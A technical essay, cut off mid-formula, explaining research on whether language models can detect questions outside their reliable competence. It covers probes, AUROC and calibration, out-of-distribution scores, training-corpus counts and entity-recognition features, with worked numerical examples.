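# Can a language model detect that a question lies outside its reliable competence?

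## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with graded answers. The finished model will answer questions on almost any subject. It is right much more often on some subjects than on others, but its tone barely changes. The question is whether anything inside the model reflects that difference in reliability, and whether the model or anyone else can use it. Kadavath and colleagues studied a version of this question in 2022, in work that *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) calls pioneering, and much research has followed.

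Suppose a user asks a model two questions. The first is a school word problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The second asks for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Training data include a great deal of school arithmetic, much of it with the right answer attached, and a current model will answer 72. Most dissertation titles, however, appear in only a few documents. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for Kalai's dissertation title in May 2025. Each gave a plausible title, but none was correct. One model placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007, while Kalai actually earned it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. The false answers were as specific and fluent as a true one would have been.

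A model has reliable competence at a kind of question if it answers a high proportion of such questions correctly. The definition uses a rate because a single right answer may be luck. How high the rate must be depends on the use. Nineteen in twenty would be enough for a pub quiz but not for drug doses. It is also hard to decide what counts as one kind of question. A model may do badly on dissertation titles as a class and still store the title of one famous dissertation. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) say that a self-aware model should recognise such an item even within an unfamiliar domain.

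The knowledge boundary separates the questions a given model answers reliably from those it does not. Developers can reduce errors by expanding this boundary, with more data and larger models, or by getting the model to recognize which questions fall outside it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most of the progress on factual questions has come from the first approach. On questions still outside the boundary, models tend to hallucinate, which means giving a fluent answer that is false or has no support in what the model learned. Yona and colleagues would limit the term to errors that the model states confidently, so a wrong answer with an honest hedge would not count.

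### Unfamiliar, unstored or wrong

People who ask whether a model "knows what it does not know" often conflate three facts that can easily vary separately: whether the text of the question is unfamiliar, whether the model stores the fact or skill it needs, and whether its answer will be right.

Unfamiliar material is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. The term is ambiguous because a detector built on top of a model has its own training data. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on general trivia and tested them on politicians' birth years. Those questions are OOD for the detectors, but the underlying model was presumably trained on a lot of text about politicians. Unfamiliar text can also be easy, such as a simple sum written in eccentric spelling. The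 dissertation question, by contrast, has ordinary wording but requires a fact the model lacks.

Whether a model stores a fact is hard to establish because its answers can depend on how the question is worded. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, treats a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. The model possesses the knowledge if at least one wording of the question gives the right answer a probability above some threshold. The knowledge lies inside what the survey calls the outward boundary only if every wording that the testers try succeeds. Some facts that the model stores therefore fall outside this boundary, because the model misses them when the question is phrased awkwardly. A tester can show that a model stores a fact with one success, but can never quite show that it doesn't, since an untried wording might succeed.

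A model can also answer correctly without having stored the answer. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, which Seo and colleagues list among the things that mislead detectors. Chance also affects how the model writes its answer. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same question may get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. A detector that runs before the model answers cannot predict these draws, so in ordinary use it can at most estimate the chance of a right answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues remove this randomness by making the model always choose its most likely token.

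Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much anyone learns. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin, where a model that assigns heads a 50% probability cannot improve its prediction of the next toss by learning more. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also classifies the uncertainty in questions with several valid answers as aleatoric. If a model is asked to name a city in France, its probability spreads over Paris, Lyon, Lille and other correct answers. If it is asked for an obscure person's birthday, its probability may spread just as widely over dates of which only one is correct. A detector that measures only the spread cannot distinguish these cases,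 although only the birthday question bears on the limits of the model's competence.

### How training supplies feedback

Training gives a model feedback in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text and is corrected by the token that actually follows. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete account of how one family of open models was built, reports using 15 to 22 trillion tokens for all but the smallest model. Most of what a model stores comes from this stage, but some facts get far more correction than others. A fact repeated in thousands of documents gets thousands of corrections, while a fact in one document gets one, or a few if the developers reuse the text. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower limit on errors for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training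 text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

In the later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The reward is verifiable when an automatic check can establish that the output is correct, for instance by comparing the final number with a known answer or running a program's tests. Such checks do not exist for every field. To train the reasoning of their largest model, the K2 Team chose 7,500 hard tasks, mainly from mathematics, science and coding. Where no automatic check exists, a second model can grade the output against a written rubric, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls "semi-verifiable". This allows some attempts in those fields to be graded, though less reliably.

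A domain has dense feedback if training supplied many examples or graded attempts with a reliable verdict on what is right, and sparse feedback if it supplied few. Specialists in reinforcement learning (training by reward) use these words differently, calling a reward sparse when it arrives only at the end of a long attempt. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the reward for a mathematical solution this way. School mathematics can therefore have sparse rewards in their sense and still be a domain with dense feedback, because a model makes many attempts and receives a reliable verdict on each.

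### Hidden states and probes

A model processes text in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds at a given layer for a given token as it predicts the next token. The K2 Team's 7B model, which has about seven billion adjustable numbers in its main body, has 36 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A question of twenty tokens therefore produces 720 hidden states. Researchers who want to predict whether a model will answer correctly generally use the hidden state at the last token of the question, because by then the model has processed the whole question but written none of the answer.

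A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off hidden states. It is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The recipe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use is about as simple as a probe can be. Let the model answer a few thousand questions and mark the answers. Average the hidden states from the questions it got right, average those from the questions it got wrong, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, *w*, is a direction in the space of hidden states. With *m* for the point midway between the two averages, the probe gives a new hidden state *h* the score

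score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / |*w*|

which measures how far *h* lies from the midpoint along that direction.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096. If the hidden states for right answers average (3, 1) and those for wrong answers average (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0) and *m* is (2, 1). A new question with hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the side of success. Its second number, though large, doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there.

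### Present, readable, used

The claim that a model "has a signal" of its own competence can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. It can mean that the signal exists, in that the model's hidden states differ systematically between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. It can mean that an outside observer can extract the signal, given access to the hidden states and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Or it can mean that the model itself uses the signal in deciding what to write.

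A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a signal is absent, because the signal may exist in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. The possibility that a probe extracts information the model does not use has caused more trouble. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, named this as a main limitation of the method, since a probe is a separate program and its success does not show that the original model uses the same information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from an image model that counts objects. A probe read the count accurately from the model's final-layer states, but replacing those states did not change the model's answer. At middle layers, replacing the states changed the answer even though probes recovered little there.

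Evidence of use therefore has to come from intervention. The commonest kind is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction, such as *w*, to the hidden states while the model is running and see how its behaviour changes. If adding *w* makes a model stop saying "I don't know" and subtracting it brings the phrase back, that counts for something which no amount of accurate reading can supply. (It does not settle everything, since a large enough push may disturb much else.)

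A probe may predict a model's successes and failures well without detecting self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues divide the contents of a hidden state into information about the question, which any competent reader could have, and information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can predict many of its failures by detecting that a question is about history. Self-knowledge, in the strict sense, is information about the model's own chance of success beyond what the question reveals to any reader. One way to look for it is to compare two probes that predict the same model's successes. A self-probe uses that model's own hidden states, and a cross-model probe uses those of a different model that has processed the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) base their experiments in *Masked by Consensus* on this comparison. If the cross-model probe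 predicts just as well, the prediction probably relies on information about the question, though there are complications.

A model can use what it detects about its competence through abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as distinct from refusing a harmful request. Developers can train for abstention directly. For answerable factual questions, the K2 Team gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.25 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A model can also express verbalised confidence, a probability or hedge that it states in words when asked how sure it is. The model generates this statement like any other text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities or what a probe finds.

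### Scoring a detector

Whatever its source, such a signal usually becomes a number attached to each answer, and that number should meet two separate requirements. First, right answers should get higher numbers than wrong ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a right answer) above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is pure chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Second, the number should be calibrated, meaning that the stated or computed probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers that get 0.8 should be correct.

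Four answers are enough to work through the difference.

| Answer | Score | Score after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.10 |

There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer at 0.9 beats both wrong ones. The right answer at 0.6 beats the wrong one at 0.2 and loses to the one at 0.7. Three pairs out of four are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Now halve every score. No answer overtakes another, the same three pairs are in order, and the AUROC is still 0.75. Calibration has changed, though. The original scores averaged 0.6 when half the answers were right, a little too high; the halved ones average 0.3, which is further off and in the other direction. (Four answers are far too few to measure calibration properly. A real test sorts many answers into groups by score and checks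 each group.)

A detector can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues imagine one that gives a score of 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is then a tie, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than bad ranking. An engineer can rescale the scores to match the observed accuracy on a set of marked answers. But rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot raise the AUROC, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) sets out formally, so a detector that ranks answers badly needs better information. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and withholds its lowest-scoring answers until only 5% of those it gives are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its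 right answers, and with 0.85 it still has to withhold about 28%. They find that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

A high AUROC can also come from mixing questions from different fields. If half the questions come from a field where the model is right 95% of the time and half from a field where it is right 5% of the time, a detector that only recognises the field has an AUROC of 0.95 over the whole set. Within either field, its AUROC is 0.5, which is the same as chance.

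## Measuring how unfamiliar a text is

A program trained to translate Spanish will do badly on Catalan, and one trained on news may make mistakes on a medical leaflet. One simple way to find the limits of a model's competence is therefore to measure how much a text differs from the training data, and to distrust the model when the difference is large. Researchers first built scores of this difference for image classifiers and later adapted them to text. The scores are appealing partly because they don't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong.

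### Four scores, step by step

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. (Softmax is the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) If an image classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for truck, the score is 0.55, the largest of the three. For an input *x* and possible labels *k*:

MSP(*x*) = max over *k* of *p*(*k* | *x*)

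A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. A language model makes this kind of choice at every token, with its whole vocabulary as the labels, so researchers usually average the values over the text.

Perplexity uses the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, which need not be the most likely one. For an output of *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × sum of log *p*(each token | *x* and the tokens before it) )

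An output of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had picked each token from four equally likely ones. High perplexity counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. The same formula can measure how predictable a prompt is.

The Mahalanobis distance compares hidden states instead of probabilities. An engineer runs several thousand texts from the intended domain through the model and averages each text's hidden states over its tokens, so that every text becomes a single point. Together the points form a cloud with a centre *μ* and a covariance matrix *C*, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The squared distance of a new text *z* from the cloud is

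MD(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ scales each deviation according to the normal spread in its direction. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, and the cloud were centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 100 in the first number and 1 in the second. A text at (30, 0) would have a distance of 900/100 = 9, and a text at (0, 3) would have the same distance, 9/1 = 9, although it is much closer to the centre in straight-line distance.

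The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second cloud, which the engineer builds from a broad sample of general text:

RMD(*z*) = MD to the in-domain cloud − MD to the background cloud

If the background cloud in the example has the same centre and a variance of 100 in both numbers, the text at (30, 0) is 9 from each cloud, so its relative distance is 0. The text at (0, 3) is 9 from the in-domain cloud but only 0.09 from the background, so its relative distance is 8.91. The first text is unusual relative to both clouds, while the second is ordinary text from outside the domain.

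| Score | Input it needs | Sign of unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | Low value |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the tokens in the text | High value |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states and a sample of in-domain text | High value |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, and a sample of general text | High value |

### A summariser trained on BBC news

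Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared perplexity with the two distances on models built for a single task. One was PEGASUS, a summariser that they trained further on BBC news articles with short summaries. They then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from a collection of 38 publishers, stories from Reddit, and casual dialogues. In this experiment, OOD means outside the BBC data, and the AUROC treats OOD text as the positive case.

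Perplexity did fairly well on the Reddit stories, with an AUROC of 0.91. On CNN and Daily Mail articles its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, because the model's summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. With a second model, which translated English into French, perplexity was also worse than chance on legal, medical and computing texts and on subtitles, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.39.

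Perplexity measures how predictable an output is, and a bad output can be very predictable. A common failure of the summariser was to return "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. The model probably assigns a high probability to every token in a stock phrase like this, so perplexity is low even though the summary is bad.

The distances did much better. Ren and colleagues fitted the in-domain cloud to 10,000 BBC examples and the background cloud to 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of web pages. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.65 on the hidden states of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the relative distance had 0.83. The relative distance reached 0.96 on the hidden states of the summaries, and it exceeded 0.99 for the Reddit stories and the dialogues. In translation, the relative distance of the input scored about 0.80 or more on every out-of-domain set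 except the legal texts, where it fell to 0.39. The legal texts shared nearly half of their distinct words with the training data, more than any other set, and the model translated them well. The score therefore failed to detect that the legal texts were out-of-domain, but it would not have misled anyone who used it to decide which translations to trust.

To decide which outputs a system should withhold, Ren and colleagues ranked all the outputs by perplexity and again by relative distance, converted both ranks to percentiles, and added them. The system can then withhold the outputs with the highest sums. To check the method, they had people rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two measures put all items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Over BBC and foreign articles together, tau was 0.300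 for perplexity, 0.385 for the distance of the summary and 0.415 for the sum. When they withheld summaries in order of the sum, they removed those of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept almost all the BBC and CNN summaries until they had withheld 30% of the total.

Within the BBC articles alone, perplexity still had a tau of 0.256 with the human ratings, but the distance had a tau of only 0.053, so it barely indicated which of two BBC summaries was better. Most of the distance's value on the mixed set therefore came from separating collections that the model summarised well from collections that it summarised badly.

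### What an average hides

Averaging a text's hidden states can also remove the evidence that the text is unfamiliar. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy case in which every text has two tokens. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in in-domain texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in out-of-domain texts. No in-domain token is near an out-of-domain token, but all the texts average to roughly (0, 0), so a distance computed from the averages cannot separate the two kinds of text.

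AP-OOD (the letters stand for attention pooling) uses weighted averages instead. It learns a set of directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on from in-domain texts. For each direction, a token gets more weight the further its hidden state points that way, and a number β sets how strongly the weights differ. The distance is

*d*² = sum over *j* of ( *w*ⱼ · pooled text − *w*ⱼ · pooled corpus )²

where the pooled text is the weighted average for direction *j* over one text's tokens, and the pooled corpus is the same average over the tokens of all the training texts. With β at 0 all tokens weigh the same, and with as many directions as a hidden state has numbers, the formula turns back into the Mahalanobis distance.

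Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment. On the hidden states of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC rose from 0.69 with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to 0.97 with the new method. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-domain texts, the share of out-of-domain texts wrongly accepted fell from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7%, averaged over four out-of-domain collections. In translation, the share of out-of-domain sentences wrongly accepted fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%.

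Perplexity was one of the stronger scores for translation in these tests. On computing texts it had an AUROC of 0.91, where Ren and colleagues had found 0.34 with the same language pair and training collection. The underlying models differed, since Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps and Ren and colleagues for two million. Evidently a probability score that works on one model can tend to rate unfamiliar texts as more familiar on another. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the contrast with summarisation to aleatoric uncertainty. An article has many good summaries, so the model spreads probability over them even when the article is familiar, whereas a sentence has far fewer good translations.

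### Strange wording and hard questions

A question can be easy to answer even if its text is unfamiliar, and unanswerable even if its text is familiar, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text may not help find wrong answers. How much it helps depends on the mixture of questions, as four questions about France show.

| | Ordinary wording | Strange wording |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | What is the capital of France? | wich citty iz teh capittal ov Frants |
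| Unanswerable | How many people were asleep in Paris at midnight on 1 January 1700? | hw menny peeple woz asleap in Parris at midnite on 1 Janury 1700 |

Suppose the model answers 100 questions of each type, getting every easy one right and making up a number for every unanswerable one. A detector that recognises strange wording without error flags 200 questions. The model is right on half of these and on half of the 200 that the detector doesn't flag. The detector therefore has an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar text but 0.5 for detecting wrong answers.

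If we change only the mixture, so that 10 of 100 easy questions and 90 of 100 unanswerable ones have strange wording, the AUROC for wrong answers becomes 0.90. When we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, the wrongly answered question has the stranger wording in 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9), and the two tie in another 18%, which count as half. The detector and the model are the same as before, but in the new test set most of the strangely worded questions are also unanswerable.

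Translation systems handle some kinds of unfamiliar text well and others badly. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested them on two kinds: sentences on other subjects, such as law and medicine, and sentences in a closely related language, such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish. Quality was measured in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. When the subject changed, the average score fell only from 46.9 to 43.3, but when the language changed, it fell from 60.5 to 18.3. Given a Catalan sentence about working until ten at night, one model copied it out in Catalan instead of translating it.

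They then filtered the input with several scores, setting each threshold to discard about a fifth of the familiar sentences. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed 63% of the sentences on foreign subjects, but average translation quality stayed almost the same, at 43.1, because the discarded translations were about as good as the rest. Filtering by maximum softmax probability lowered the average to 33.4, because it mostly removed the better translations. Filtering helped with foreign languages, where the unfamiliar sentences were also the ones translated badly. Their own score, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, removed 83% of the foreign-language sentences and raised average quality from 18.3 to 33.6.

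### The objection that the scores measure something else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores are unsuited even to detecting input from a different source than the training data. Feature methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the input's hidden states are from those of the training inputs. Uncertainty methods, such as maximum softmax probability, measure how unsure the model is about which label to assign. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither method measures whether the input came from a different source, and that adjusting the formulas won't change this.

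Nearly all their experiments used images. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Because the classifier had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, their hidden states overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. Uncertainty failed for a different reason. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, show several objects, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is justifiably high even though the photograph is familiar. Uncertainty distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

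Li and colleagues kept only the hidden-state dimensions that best separated one foreign collection, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the foreign images to choose those dimensions, and dimensions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

The argument about overlapping hidden states is weaker for a language model, which has to represent a great many distinctions to predict text of every kind, whereas a classifier of three objects doesn't need to represent anything beyond those objects. Li and colleagues find that larger models with broader training separate foreign images better, but the improvement is slow. Even with the largest model they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained using the foreign images had an error of over 5% on hard cases.

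Their point about uncertainty applies almost unchanged to language models, because an easy question with many right answers also spreads out a language model's probabilities. Their only test on text used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the threshold let 95% of familiar examples pass, more than 92% of examples from two other collections also passed, so the method detected little of the foreign text. This need not harm the user, because one of the two collections poses the same task, and the model may handle it well.

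Li and colleagues also consider models that estimate how probable an input is, which is what a language model does when it computes the perplexity of a prompt. Deciding between two sources takes the ratio

*p*(*x* | other source) / *p*(*x* | training source)

and the bottom half does not determine the whole. The relative Mahalanobis distance comes close to supplying the top half. If both clouds are bell-shaped, each distance is, apart from a constant, −2 times the logarithm of a probability, so their difference behaves like the logarithm of this ratio. This may be why subtracting the background helped so much with the BBC summariser.

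### When the training data are most of the web

The subtraction needs a background that differs from the training data. General web text works well for a model trained on BBC articles. But such text makes up a large part of a current general-purpose model's training data, so the two clouds would nearly coincide and the relative distance would be close to zero for almost any text.

It is hard to say what the in-domain cloud should contain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that outsiders usually cannot tell exactly what a language model's training data covers. For models that handle images as well as text, *OODBench* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and foreign data ill-defined. Hofmann and colleagues add that training has several phases with different data, and that it is unclear which phase should define "familiar". To get a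 clean case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adds errors to the test texts.

Darrin and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose developers had not specifically trained it on German. They asked it to translate sentences into English and tested whether several scores could identify the German ones. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.59, the likelihood of the output 0.54, and the Mahalanobis distance 0.66. Their uniform-distribution score reached only 0.58, although it had averaged 0.95 on foreign languages with the small translation models. The best result, 0.71, came from comparing the model's output probabilities with those for a stored set of familiar sentences. The evidence is limited to one language and one model, but the drop from the small models' results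 is large.

Some recent work still measures distance but changes the reference points. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) selects reference tokens with a test of correctness. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures two distances, one to the features of correct predictions and one to those of incorrect ones. This approach solves the problem of the missing training data but requires answers marked as correct or incorrect. It also no longer measures unfamiliarity, and it closely resembles a probe.

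### Reasoning errors as foreign input

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, compare a hallucination to the label an image classifier gives an object that belongs to none of its classes, since the classifier still has to assign one. A language model choosing its next token is also a classifier, with a label for every token in its vocabulary. They therefore apply two scores from image classification at each token of a written solution and average them over the solution.

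The stronger of the two, called fDBD, measures how far the final hidden state *z* lies from the point where the model would prefer a different token. The last step of the model gives each token *c* a score *w*_c · *z* + *b*_c, and the highest score marks the preferred token. The distance from *z* to the boundary with a rival is

*D* = | (*w*_top − *w*_rival) · *z* + (*b*_top − *b*_rival) | / | *w*_top − *w*_rival |

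With *w*_top = (3, 1), *w*_rival = (0, 1), no *b* terms and *z* = (2, 5), the distance is 6/3 = 2, so the hidden state would have to move two units before the rival's score passed the top score. The method averages this distance over the strongest rivals and divides the average by the distance from *z* to the average hidden state in training. Small values suggest an error.

The test questions were commonsense questions (CSQA), school word problems (GSM8K) and algebra questions (AQuA). The values are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

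| Model and questions | Perplexity | fDBD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The score also beat three methods that compare several sampled answers to the same question, and it adds less than a millisecond per token. Liu and colleagues report that its advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer may be only a few tokens long.

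It is doubtful whether this still measures unfamiliarity. Nobody can compute the average hidden state over a large model's training data, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the model would favour no token over any other. For Llama-3.2-3B that point is zero. In a test with their other score, zero worked better than an average computed from real training questions for the task (0.66 against 0.63). The formula then depends on the training data only through the model's weights. It measures how strongly the model prefers one token to the others, which in Li and colleagues' terms is an uncertainty score. It can also be computed only as the model writes, so it can't warn anyone before an answer begins. School word problems are also familiar to current models, so the errors the score catches are mostly slips on familiar material.

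### Counting in the corpus itself

For the few models whose developers publish the training data, researchers can check whether a given text appeared in it. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama corpus to count any phrase in it. They had a 7B model trained on that corpus answer questions from three collections, then counted how often each run of one to five tokens (an n-gram) from the question and the answer occurred in the corpus.

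The counts predicted errors only weakly. For open trivia questions, the frequency of a question's n-grams had an AUROC of about 0.6. For questions about a supplied passage, it had no measurable relation to correctness. The model's own probabilities for its answer predicted errors better in every collection. Adding the counts to these probabilities raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, a harder collection, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but the results varied widely between runs. In one classifier that Zhang and colleagues inspected, the counts helped by isolating 57 wrong outputs. In all the examples they print from this group, the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer, an error that is useful to catch but has little to do with gaps in knowledge.

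The result is weak partly because new wording is common. In NQ-Open, 44.4% of the five-token runs and 21.1% of the four-token runs do not occur anywhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him". A model that failed on every new sequence of words would fail on nearly everything.

Counting subjects instead of phrases gives a clearer signal. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses corpus statistics like these to decide when a model should look something up. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces facts from the corpus to the answers of OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. It sorts questions by whether the material was in the corpus and whether the model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right.

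| Subject of the question | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Names that occur often in the corpus | 86.5% | 92.2% |
| Names that occur exactly once | 53.6% | 68.2% |
| Current events after the training data end | 32.9% | 43.8% |

The last row looks worse than it should because Ye and colleagues filtered the questions. To exclude anything the models might have learned earlier, they dropped every question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in eleven open-ended attempts. They report that a gap remains without this filter, but its size varies.

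They also trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones. For names that occur once, the 7B model's probe scored 84, while the model answered only 54% correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model stores rare facts it fails to express, but a probe can detect that an answer will be wrong even if the model doesn't store the right one. On events after the training data end, the 32B model's probes fell to about 51, compared with 71 and 78 on material from the corpus. The accuracy of the model's judgements of its own answers also fell, from roughly 80% to 54%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a right answer about an event missing from the training data is often a lucky guess.

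The results for mathematics were very different. After training with verifiable rewards, the 32B model solved 90.1% of GSM8K problems from its training data at the first attempt and 87.6% of problems held back from it. On a version with changed names and numbers, it solved 83.4%. A model may be unable to recall a birthday if the document containing it was missing from training, but a missing word problem makes little difference when the model has learned the method from thousands of others. Counting exposures therefore helps predict whether a model can recall an isolated fact, but is much less useful for predicting whether it can apply a skill.

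## Recognising known and unknown names

Researchers can count how often a name occurs in the training data only for the few models whose data are public. But exposure to a name also affects the model's hidden states. When a model processes the name of a person, film, song or city, these states differ depending on whether it can recall facts about that name, and a probe can detect the difference before the model writes anything. Researchers understand this signal better than any other internal signal of a model's competence.

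### How a model recalls a fact

In the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the title spans several tokens, and the model predicts the director's name at a later token, "by". Information from the title reaches "by" through attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of a later one. Each layer has several of these heads.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced the route in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and found much the same steps as earlier work on other models. In the early layers, attention heads merge the parts of the name into its last token, so the hidden state at "Men" comes to represent the film. Feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer, also help process the name. Later heads extract the relevant attribute from that hidden state and carry it to the last token of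 the prompt. In the 2B model, which has 26 layers, two such heads are in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the tokens they promote include "NBA" and "Clippers", and for the song "Boombastic" they include "reggae" and "Jamaican". The remaining layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

The evidence for this route comes from activation patching. Ferrando and colleagues ran the model on a prompt about a known player, saved one hidden state, and inserted it at the same place in a run about an unknown player. If the right answer for the known player is "Lakers" and the model's answer for the other is "Warriors", the effect of the insertion is

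recovery = (Lakers score − Warriors score after patching) / (the same difference in the known player's run)

If "Lakers" leads by 4 in the original run and by 3 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. A high value means that much of the information behind the answer passes through the patched location.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so the concepts share numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network trained to separate these concepts. It rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and it is active, or fires, when its direction appears in the sum.

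For a hidden state *x*, the SAE first computes a list *a* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from the list:

*a* = JumpReLU(*x* *W*_enc + *b*_enc)

rebuilt *x* = *a* *W*_dec + *b*_dec

JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The rows of *W*_dec are the directions in the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

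loss = |*x* − rebuilt *x*|² + λ × (number of active features)

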